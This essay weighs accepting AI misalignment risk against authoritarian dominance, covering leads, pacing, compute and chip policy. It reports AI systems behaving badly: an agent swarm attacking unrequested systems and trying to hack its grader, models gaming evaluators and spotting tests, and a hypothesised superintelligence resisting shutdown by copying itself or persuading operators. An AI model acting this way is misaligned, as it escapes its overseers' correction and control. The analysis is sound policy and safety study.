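# Accepting misalignment risk to prevent authoritarian dominance of advanced AI

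## The choice between two dangers

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses two dangers to the countries that build it. The first is that an AI may pursue goals its makers never gave it and become too capable for anyone to stop. The second is that an authoritarian state, which in this debate nearly always means China, may build the most capable AI before the democracies do and use it to dominate them. Guarding against the first danger takes time, which may let the authoritarian state catch up. Some people conclude that, to stay ahead, democracies should accept a greater chance of building an AI they cannot control. Others answer that such an AI would be a disaster no matter who built it.

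Suppose that a leading American developer has just trained a model that is good enough at AI research to start work on its own successor tomorrow. The model passed its safety tests, but it did a couple of odd things that nobody can explain, and some of the staff ask for three months to study it first. The nearest Chinese rival is eight months behind and does not plan to pause. If the developer takes the three months, it may find a fault that would otherwise spread to every later model, but the rival will be closer when work resumes. If it continues immediately, it keeps its lead but entrusts the design of the next model to a system it only partly understands.

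Companies already make smaller decisions of this sort. In November 2026 Anthropic, a leading American developer, put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. It wanted to improve the next model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei had American competitors in mind, though. When one American company waits and an equally advanced one does not, the country's position against China hardly changes. The choice is harder when a delay holds back every leading American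 developer at once.

### Misalignment and loss of control

An AI system is *aligned* if it reliably pursues what its developers intend, and *misaligned* if it pursues something else. Misalignment can arise because developers do not write goals into a modern AI system directly. They train it by repeatedly adjusting it so that its behaviour scores better on some measure, and what it ends up pursuing may only resemble what they wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Going for the coin and going to the spot had looked the same during training. In another experiment, feedback from people made AI systems better at convincing evaluators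 that answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) grants that the damage was small but argues that a more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe even if it was no worse aligned. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, so he has an interest in how the two companies compare, but he adds that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

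*Loss of control* is the outcome in which people can no longer correct or stop a powerful misaligned AI. At its worst, it means human extinction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it would require an AI that can undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and operates in a setting that gives it the opportunity, such as one with access to cloud computing. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch problems in time, while others find extinction plausible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the term more broadly to include people passively ceding control without any AI working against them. Racing to develop AI could also cause this passive loss of control, but the case against racing rests mainly on the active kind, in which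 an AI defeats the measures meant to contain it.

How far anyone could resist depends on how capable the AI is. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI about as capable as people at most intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests the gap could be as large as the one between us and frogs or fieldmice. The paper argues that people could not simply switch off a misaligned superintelligence. Almost any goal is harder to reach for a system that has been switched off, so the AI would have a reason to prevent it, and could copy itself elsewhere or persuade its operators to leave it on.

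### Leads and decisive advantages

The same capability might give a country with superintelligence a *decisive advantage*, a military or strategic superiority so large that no rival could resist, which is why coming second might matter so much. Nuclear weapons now allow a weaker state to deter a stronger one. An AI that could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that stopped every missile, would remove that protection. *Authoritarian dominance* means that an authoritarian state controls the most advanced AI and uses it to dominate others.

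Some analysts doubt that AI can deliver such an advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that states could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They also cite analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. If these doubters are right, coming second would be a serious setback, but a country could survive it and would have less reason to accept great danger to avoid it.

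A *lead* is how far one country's or company's best AI is ahead of another's, usually measured in months. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, the leading American company is three to nine months ahead of the others and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, to beat its American competitors and a Chinese one. In one ending, the company learns that its most capable model is misaligned and shuts it down. A companion scenario, AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, puts two strong American rivals only one month behind. With a lead that short, a company would have far less time to find out what went wrong.

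That is why a lead can appeal both to people who worry about misalignment and to people who worry about China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays urged the United States to compete fiercely, wrote that the country could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. A lead improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work, and the time used is then no longer part of the lead.

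*Racing* means developing AI faster than safety alone would justify, to get or stay ahead of a rival. *Pacing* means limiting how fast capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The developer that skips the three-month study because of its Chinese rival is racing, but it would be pacing if it did the study and then carried on. The term "pacing" came into wider use partly through a July 2026 letter in which employees of AI companies asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wrote that the world currently lacks the technical and governance tools to do this.

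### Why speed and safety compete

Safety work draws on the same resources as capability work: time, skilled staff, and *compute* (the chips and data centres that train and run AI).

Researchers spend the time on problems that a quick test does not settle. Models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour in use. Researchers also often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. In the example, they might spend most of the three months finding out whether the odd behaviour came from a harmless quirk or from a goal that the tests had missed.

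In recent months, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and Constantin reports that more than 100 others are following, including several of the most senior capability leads. Developers must also divide compute between safety and capabilities, since a chip running a safety experiment cannot train the next model at the same time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an analysis of the race to AGI, uses the common term "alignment tax" for the whole burden of safety work. It contends that developers in the American-Chinese race are keeping this tax as low as they can, citing major laboratories that had shut down safety teams. Anthropic's transfers show that this is not true of every developer.

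Competition makes the tax harder to accept. A company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing customers to one that does not, and governments are similarly tempted to skip precautions when they think other countries are taking fewer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that dividing an industry among more competitors shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. Competition for recruits may also encourage responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice and told the companies they had turned down, which then became much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company, and in the same essay he proposes legislation to slow the whole industry, which suggests that he does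 not think this effect is strong enough.

The choice becomes harder when AI helps to build its successor. If a developer produces a new generation of models every twelve months, a three-month study takes up a quarter of the cycle. If AI does enough of the research to shorten the cycle to four months, the same study takes up three quarters of it, unless AI speeds up the study too. Each month of waiting also gives up more progress than before. Amodei holds that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. He fears that this process could move too fast for people to understand and control the systems. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

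Extra time helps only if researchers have something useful to do with it. Amodei thought calls to slow down in 2023 made little sense because that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He now believes another year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. The benefit of only three months is much less certain.

### Leading, racing and refusing to wait

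People who say that the United States must "win" at AI may have any of three policies in mind.

The mildest option is to keep a general technological lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took this position in June 2026, when he said the United States had to stay ahead on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Export controls on advanced chips and better protection against theft both help maintain that lead, and neither requires a developer to skip a test.

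Racing to superintelligence is a narrower and riskier project. Its supporters want one kind of system as soon as possible, because they expect whoever has it first to gain a decisive advantage. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came close to proposing this in 2024, when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. Rendall and colleagues note that superintelligence may follow soon after AGI.

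Another position is to refuse all delay, a rule about conduct that someone could hold alongside any goal. Axios (2026), in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, quotes Bessent in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, this rules out the three-month study no matter how large the American lead is or how strangely the model behaves.

Someone can hold one of these positions and reject another. Aschenbrenner wanted to race but was willing to give up part of the lead for safety. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and argues for slowing down in the same passage. The Trump administration has largely resisted binding rules on AI, but it has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this decision as a sign that Washington has not consistently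 adopted a racing posture. Such sales may shorten the lead that racing is meant to protect.

Arguments for one policy therefore do not automatically support the others. Evidence that the Chinese government would use superior AI to coerce its neighbours is a good reason to keep a lead, but it does not show that a developer eight months ahead should skip a three-month study. That would require showing that a five-month lead would be too short or that the study would find nothing.

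### What a judge has to estimate

Whether the developer should wait depends on estimates of how much of its lead it would lose by waiting, how much risk the extra speed would add, how bad each outcome would be, and how the rival would respond.

A delay can shorten the developer's lead by more or less time than the delay itself lasts. If the rival advances at a steady rate, waiting three months shortens the lead by three months. The lead shrinks more if the new model would have sped up the developer's own research in the meantime, and less if the rival makes much of its progress by copying American models, since it would then have less to copy.

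The relevant risk is the *added risk*, which is how much racing increases the chance of misalignment, rather than the total chance. Suppose, for illustration, that the next model has a 10% chance of serious misalignment if the developer does the study and a 12% chance if it does not. The added risk is two percentage points. The other ten are present either way, so they are more a reason not to build the model at all than a reason not to build it quickly. Pessimists about alignment therefore do not always favour delay. Someone who thinks alignment is easy will put the added risk of skipping the study near zero, but so will someone who thinks it is so hard that three months could not make a difference.

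How bad each outcome would be depends partly on facts and partly on values. Extinction is permanent. Authoritarian dominance might last a generation, or AI might help a regime make its rule permanent or nearly so, a possibility known as *lock-in*. Someone who fears lock-in will accept more misalignment risk to prevent authoritarian dominance than someone who expects the regime to fall or soften in time.

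The rival's response can change all the other figures. The example assumed that the Chinese developer would keep the same speed whatever the American developer did. It might instead speed up if it saw a chance to overtake, or slow down if it had been hurrying only out of fear of American superintelligence. Secrecy makes its response harder to predict. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports a result by Fudenberg and Koh, who modelled two firms advancing under a shared risk of disaster and found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

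Waiting is the better choice if it reduces the expected harm from losing control of AI by more than it increases the expected harm from authoritarian dominance. The four estimates supply both sides of this comparison, since each change in expected harm is the change in an outcome's probability multiplied by how bad that outcome would be.

Better estimates would not settle two further questions. The first is whether "winning" is a coherent aim when alignment may fail. If the first superintelligence is American and nobody can control it, it is hard to see how the United States has won, since the AI itself might end up on top of the international order, as Rendall and colleagues warn. The second is who has the right to impose the risk. An American company or government would make the decision, but an uncontrolled superintelligence would also endanger people in Brazil, Nigeria and China, who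 have no vote in the matter.

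## The argument for staying ahead

The argument for accepting some misalignment risk to stay ahead of China rests on four premises:

1. The first state to build sufficiently advanced AI may gain a decisive advantage.
2. An authoritarian state with that advantage would use it to repress its own people and dominate others, perhaps permanently.
3. That state will keep developing AI even if the democracies stop.
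4. Moving faster makes authoritarian dominance less likely, and this does more good than the added risk of misalignment does harm.

If all four claims are true, democracies should stay ahead and accept some added risk to do so. Advocates argue at length for the first three but rarely for the fourth, and none discussed here says how much added risk would be too much.

The argument works even if a decisive advantage is far from certain. If the result could be permanent subjugation, a one-in-five chance of such an advantage is reason enough to act. But anyone who reasons this way also cannot dismiss a one-in-twenty chance of extinction from loss of control as speculative.

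### How strong the premises are

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known defence of these premises in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. His example of what a technological lead can do is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition had guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner puts the technological gap at 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. If AI improves itself very quickly, he thinks a few months might be enough.

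The comparison has weaknesses, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition had already built its better weapons and trained people to use them. A country ahead in AI may at first have only better designs, and a rival could catch up or interfere while the leader builds the weapons. The United States might also build them more slowly than China would. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that China's manufacturing and defence industrial base is more than twice the size of America's. He wants the largest possible American lead, but concedes that China may be far better placed to turn powerful AI into military strength. Aschenbrenner's answer is that robots could build the factories, and that superhuman hacking might disable an enemy's forces without any new weapons.

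Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, two critics of racing, argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that AI would give a country a decisive advantage only if it produced a sudden leap in military capability and defeated nuclear deterrence. If the gains came gradually, other states would build their own systems and stay roughly level. A country might then benefit more from spreading AI through its economy than from inventing it first, and democracies would have little reason to race to superintelligence.

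Part of the argument would hold even if no country could use AI to conquer the others. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei imagines several powers in that position, each using AI to repress its own people, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. This possibility is a good reason to deny the Chinese government advanced chips, but a weaker reason to build AI faster in the United States, since an American system would not free anyone in China if the Chinese government had its own a year later.

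The argument that AI could make a dictatorship permanent starts from the fact that ordinary dictatorships need soldiers and police, who might refuse orders or join a coup. Aschenbrenner argues that a robotic force loyal to one leader would remove this weakness, and Amodei makes much the same point. There is good evidence that the Chinese government would use AI for repression, because it already does so in Xinjiang, where security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. It is harder to know how it would treat other countries. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, and relies on the record of similar regimes.

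The case for taking risks is much weaker if a dominant China would bully its neighbours but leave their governments standing. The argument also assumes that a democracy would behave better with the same power. Amodei's second-greatest worry, after the Chinese Communist Party, is democracies that are strong in AI. His concern is that AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards that normally keep an army from turning on its own citizens. He still wants to arm democracies with AI, within limits. The more similarly China and a democracy would behave, the less added risk is worth taking to affect which one wins.

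One argument for staying ahead is that China might not stop if the democracies did. Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". Arms control in the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could have gained much by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, he argues, the temptation to cheat would be too great. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also expects authoritarian governments to spend enormous sums to catch up, according to remarks quoted in Freethink's *How AI is being drafted for a digital cold war*.

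If these predictions are wrong and China would hold back as long as the United States did, joint restraint would reduce both dangers, and racing would waste that chance. The argument also requires that China be able to catch up. If Chinese developers cannot get close without American chips, export controls alone may preserve the American lead.

Even if the first three premises are true, racing could be a mistake. A developer might add a lot of risk to gain only a few weeks, or hurry so much that its rival hurries too.

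### What the advocates propose

Aschenbrenner's most urgent demand is better security. "The US has a lead. We just have to keep it," he writes. He thinks Chinese spies could easily steal the algorithms or weights of American models. A state that stole an AI capable of doing AI research, and then took fewer precautions than the Americans, might reach superintelligence first. He therefore wants developers to lock down their laboratories, build their computing clusters in the United States and work with the military. In his plan, once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference in exchange for accepting safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that treating AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world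 he describes more likely.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024) that "the only winners will be machines" in such a race.

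Amodei's later *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) makes the terms of membership clearer. Less democratic countries could join if they met the coalition's standards. Members would defend one another and would have to reject AI-powered repression. This last condition makes the offer much less attractive to Beijing, because the Chinese Communist Party would have to give up some of the tools it uses to stay in power. The coalition may therefore find it easier to attract undecided countries than to attract China, the adversary that matters most. Amodei allows for this, and argues that democracies would at least be in the best position to contain any country that stayed out.

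The *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which all 12 commissioners approved, contains the most direct call to race. Its first recommendation is a Manhattan Project-like programme for AGI. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give items the project needs a "DX rating", which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. The commission defines AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most people call superintelligence. The recommendation does not mention safety. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover", and that the commission had largely left the method to the executive branch.

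Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes a continuing contest, with no finish line, over who has the best models, who adopts them fastest, whose technology the world uses, and which countries stay politically stable. The company sketches two possible futures. In one, the US government has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and curbed distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China waits until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models gain in 2028. In the other, the US government has done too little and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply abroad.

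Most of Anthropic's proposals would hold China back or promote American exports, which makes the plan easier to defend than a Manhattan Project. But Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, and *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, accuses Anthropic of ignoring contrary evidence. A two-scenario format also leaves out some important cases, such as a large American lead that ends in loss of control over AI.

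### A lead as a safety measure

The strongest version of the argument should appeal even to someone who worries only about misalignment. A country that is well ahead can pause to fix a dangerous model without being overtaken, which it couldn't do in a close race.

In an early 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that time making its systems safe and still be in front. Aschenbrenner also imagines a six-month delay at a critical moment, or a period in which developers put much of their compute into alignment. If the rival advances steadily, a developer 24 months ahead can stop for six months and still have an 18-month lead, while one only two months ahead would end up four months behind.

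Amodei points out that a country can gain a lead either by accelerating or by holding its adversary back, and that accelerating uses up the time the lead was supposed to create. He prefers export controls because they widen the gap without making anyone at home less careful. On this version of the argument, staying ahead need not add any risk.

Racing now to be careful later is harder to justify. Suppose a developer skips three months of safety work this year, lengthens its lead by three months, and spends those months on safety next year. It does the same amount of safety work in total, so it gains only if the later work is more useful. It might be, because researchers would have more capable models to study and better AI to help them. But any fault the developer misses this year may spread to later models in the meantime.

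A more basic objection is that the leader may never use its lead to work on safety. In Anthropic's good scenario, democracies use their "breathing room" to set rules and norms for AI, but the company never describes a developer slowing down to work on alignment. Chhabra asked senators to keep "as large of a lead as possible", and anyone with that goal would see each month spent on safety as a loss. American competitors would also overtake a developer that stopped alone, however far behind China was.

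Amodei argues that one law can solve the problem of domestic competition by requiring every American developer to take the same precautions at once. No authority can do this for the United States and China. He also thinks an American lead over China makes such a law easier to pass. He considered critics of AI regulation "absolutely correct" when they warned that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, and a large enough lead would remove that objection.

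A lead over China might not remove the objection to pausing in practice, since politicians can say that China is catching up whatever the size of the gap. The United States was ahead when Bessent ruled out a pause. Anthropic's training delay in November is some evidence on the other side, but the delay was voluntary, and nothing obliged the company's competitors to follow.

Aschenbrenner can reply, correctly, that a lead at least gives a country the choice, but the country also needs a way to commit itself to using the time. It could decide in advance which test results would trigger a delay, how long the delay would last and who could end it early. Amodei's six months out of 24 was only an illustration, and he admitted to Schneider that the whole plan "may be futile". In June 2026 he proposed mandatory outside testing and a government power to block unsafe models, which would force developers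 to spend at least some of the lead. By September he was calling for a slowdown.

### Defence and supremacy

Some advocates want to prevent any authoritarian state from dominating the democracies, while others want the democracies, or the United States alone, to be supreme. A country can defend itself with a modest lead, rough equality or a nuclear deterrent that still works, any of which might leave time for safety, but a country that wants supremacy has no obvious point at which to stop.

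After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic said that authoritarian countries must not use AI "to establish global military dominance". Katzke and Futerman think advocates of racing generally share this defensive aim and want to protect the United States rather than expand its power. Aschenbrenner mostly fits that description. He wants American military preeminence, but he would use it to offer rivals a deal and then leave them alone.

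Amodei starts from defence, but he also wants his coalition to press its adversaries to stop competing. He hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to weaken autocracies from within. In a Wall Street Journal article he co-wrote, Amodei (2025) urged the incoming Trump administration to establish a "historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". Chhabra made the clearest request for supremacy in his testimony, where he offered senators ways to extend "American dominance in AI". The commission wants "U.S. AGI leadership" but does not say what the United States should do with it.

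The two aims are hard to separate if AI can give a decisive advantage. Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI can defend against powerful AI, and that a small lead may keep growing because each generation of AI helps build the next. Parity would then be unstable, and the only safe position would be in the lead. Chhabra reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that Beijing seeks "run-the-table dominance" and has no interest in coexistence.

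If progress is more gradual, equality is safer and the defensive aim requires much less. Pursuing supremacy also threatens rivals, a problem that defence mostly avoids. Katzke and Futerman note that phrases such as "robust military superiority" give China and Russia good reason to fear for their security, whatever the writer intended. Someone who accepts only the defensive aim should therefore ask how long a lead must be to prevent domination, and treat any lead beyond that as time available for safety work.

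## How large the lead is and what caution costs

A longer lead leaves more time for safety work, but people measure the lead in different ways. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two measures. The backward-looking gap is how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now, and the forward-looking gap is how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model.

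People who quote a lead in months usually mean the backward-looking gap, because they can measure it. But a pause uses up the forward-looking gap, which can only be forecast and so is always less certain.

### Compute, models and use

The American lead is widest in compute. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated in November 2025 that America had ten times as much compute as China, and he thought this gave it a lead of one to two years (*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Astral Codex Ten).

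The gap in computing power between the largest American and Chinese data centres is at least that wide. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the computing power of a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. They estimated the buildings' power capacity from satellite photographs of the cooling equipment, and the mix of chips inside from Huawei's sales. Their estimate was equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus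 2 has now.

A country can spread its chips over many sites, so one campus is weak evidence about the national total. Chip production is better evidence, and Huawei is even further behind on that measure. It is short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but it also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte as Huawei by then. Together these figures put Huawei's 2028 computing output at about 1% of Nvidia's. Chinese developers are still building what they can. DeepSeek wants a site with more chips than Horinger has running today, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

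The best American and Chinese models are much closer in capability than the compute figures would suggest. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index by estimating how hard each test is and how capable a model must be to earn its scores. On this index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted in spring 2025 that China would probably catch up that year, but it did not. DeepSeek's December 2025 model scored 145, and OpenAI's model from the same month scored 152. Epoch AI measures progress at the frontier at 14 points a year, so the seven-point gap is about six months of progress.

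The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI renewed debate about the size of the lead in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a very large model whose weights anyone can download. scaling01 placed it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index. It was less than two months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives more weight to agents and short coding problems. scaling01 also projected when Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. They would do so about nine months after that launch if the two fastest Chinese developers kept up their pace, and 11 months after it on the trend for China as a whole.

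Other reports make the gap look small. *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (Caixin Global, 2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, gave about 3% in October. These percentages are differences in performance scores, which do not convert directly into time. When the best models score close to the maximum on a test, two or three points can represent many months of work.

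The size of the lead also depends on the test. American and British government testers measured the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that it scored 32.2%, while top American models averaged 76.2%. For someone worried about military advantage, that difference matters more than a near-tie in web page design. Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), a comparison from a Chinese technology site, found Chinese models near parity in ordinary conversation but one to two years from catching up in long, complex programming tasks.

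Scaling01 thinks the index understates the American lead because American companies were holding back their strongest models. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Five to nine months is therefore a reasonable working range for the lead in models. The lower end is the gap measured in July, and the upper end is closer to the time available for a pause.

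It is harder to say who leads in using AI. Alexander expects China to do best here, through a "fast follow" strategy of accepting models one or two years behind America's but building them into robots, drones and factories sooner. Lower prices also help China. CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) describes many companies choosing Chinese models over stronger but more expensive American ones. But the political scientist Jeffrey Ding points out in ChinAI that Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong cloud companies.

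A lead in AI is not necessarily decisive, though it is often treated as if it were. The United States has been about seven months ahead of China since 2023 but has not been able to dictate terms to it. A lead of five to nine months is also far shorter than the 20 to 30 years in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example, so it could be decisive only if AI began to improve much faster.

### How a lead leaks

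Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones but are only months behind, partly because they can use what the Americans have already done. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides China's capabilities into homegrown ones, which rest on domestic chips, talent and data, and those derived from the United States. The derived ones come through smuggled chips, espionage, returning employees and, above all, distillation.

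Developers who distil a stronger model train their own model on its answers, and can also have it grade their model's work. Both methods are much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic says it has traced distillation campaigns to Chinese laboratories, but nobody outside those laboratories knows how much they gained. As indirect evidence, scaling01 notes that since the autumn of 2025 the fastest Chinese developers have improved more quickly than the American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less compute. Distillation could explain this, but they may also have improved faster because following is easier than leading, or because they trained specifically for well-known tests.

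Smuggling has a more measurable effect. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Legal chip sales could have a larger effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

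Theft is potentially the fastest way to close the lead, since someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once. A thief can also take an unreleased model, which a company using distillation cannot reach.

Because of these leaks, racing can also speed up the rival. When an American company releases a stronger model three months early, Chinese developers can copy it three months early, so the company loses some of the lead it gained by hurrying. It keeps more of that lead if it uses the model only internally and its security is good enough.

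The same leaks affect how much of its lead the United States would lose by pausing. Suppose Chinese developers are nine months from matching the best American model, and a third of their speed comes from American models and chips. If the United States cut off those sources, catching up would take them 13.5 months. The extra 4.5 months would be more than enough for a three-month safety study. A pause alone would not gain that time, because Chinese developers could keep distilling the American models already on the market. This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer think the important question is "What would the US-China gap look like if we slowed down?"

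### The price of caution

Alexander's 2025 essay estimates what safety rules cost. He considered laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and protect whistleblowers. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models, at $5 million and $15 million, so he allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work. He expected OpenAI's next major model to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He allowed perhaps another 1% for outside audits and technology to track chips' locations. If the total were 2%, America could train a model 9.8 times the size of China's best instead of ten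 times.

That is a rough estimate from one writer's informal conversations, but the conclusion would still hold for those laws if the estimate were several times too low. It does not apply to proposals that make developers wait. Alexander valued a tenfold compute advantage at one to two years, so a 1% cost sets a developer back by two or three days. A three-month stop would set the developer back at least 30 times as far, which is like giving up between a quarter and nearly half of the chips for a training run.

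The table compares several precautions with the working range for the lead. It assumes that every leading American developer takes the same precaution and that China's AI development continues at a steady pace.

| Measure | Time | Share of a five-month lead | Share of a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and disclosure at 1% of training costs | 2–3 days | 1–2% | About 1% |
| One 14-day wait before a new model helps build others | 14 days | 9% | 5% |
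| A delay like Anthropic's in November 2026 | 6 weeks | 28% | 15% |
| The three-month study | 3 months | 60% | 33% |
| The six-month stop that Amodei once imagined | 6 months | All of it, and a month more | 67% |

A developer that produces a new generation of models every four months and waits 14 days each time loses six weeks a year. The table also leaves out any research that the delayed model would have sped up.

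Some delays set a company back less than they seem to. A company that delays only the release of a model loses sales but can continue its research. Scaling01 suggests that more thorough American testing may already add a month between finishing and releasing a model, which would make the lead look shorter than it is. A company that pauses training can still use its chips to run alignment experiments or serve customers.

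Alexander expected that stricter rules might one day slow American AI substantially, and said that competition with China would then be a relevant objection. Waits of several months are a substantial slowdown, so the objection now applies. If American developers alone stopped for six months, they could lose the lead. A three-month stop probably would not erase the lead, but it would leave them only two months ahead if the lower estimate of the lead is right.

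Chip policy still matters more than any of these delays. Alexander reports a projection that legal sales of advanced chips to China could reduce America's compute advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. By his conversion of compute into time, that reduction would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months if it lasted. He criticises David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, for opposing safety regulation in the name of competition while trying to loosen chip controls. Concern about China is a much stronger reason to oppose those sales than to reject a three-month study.

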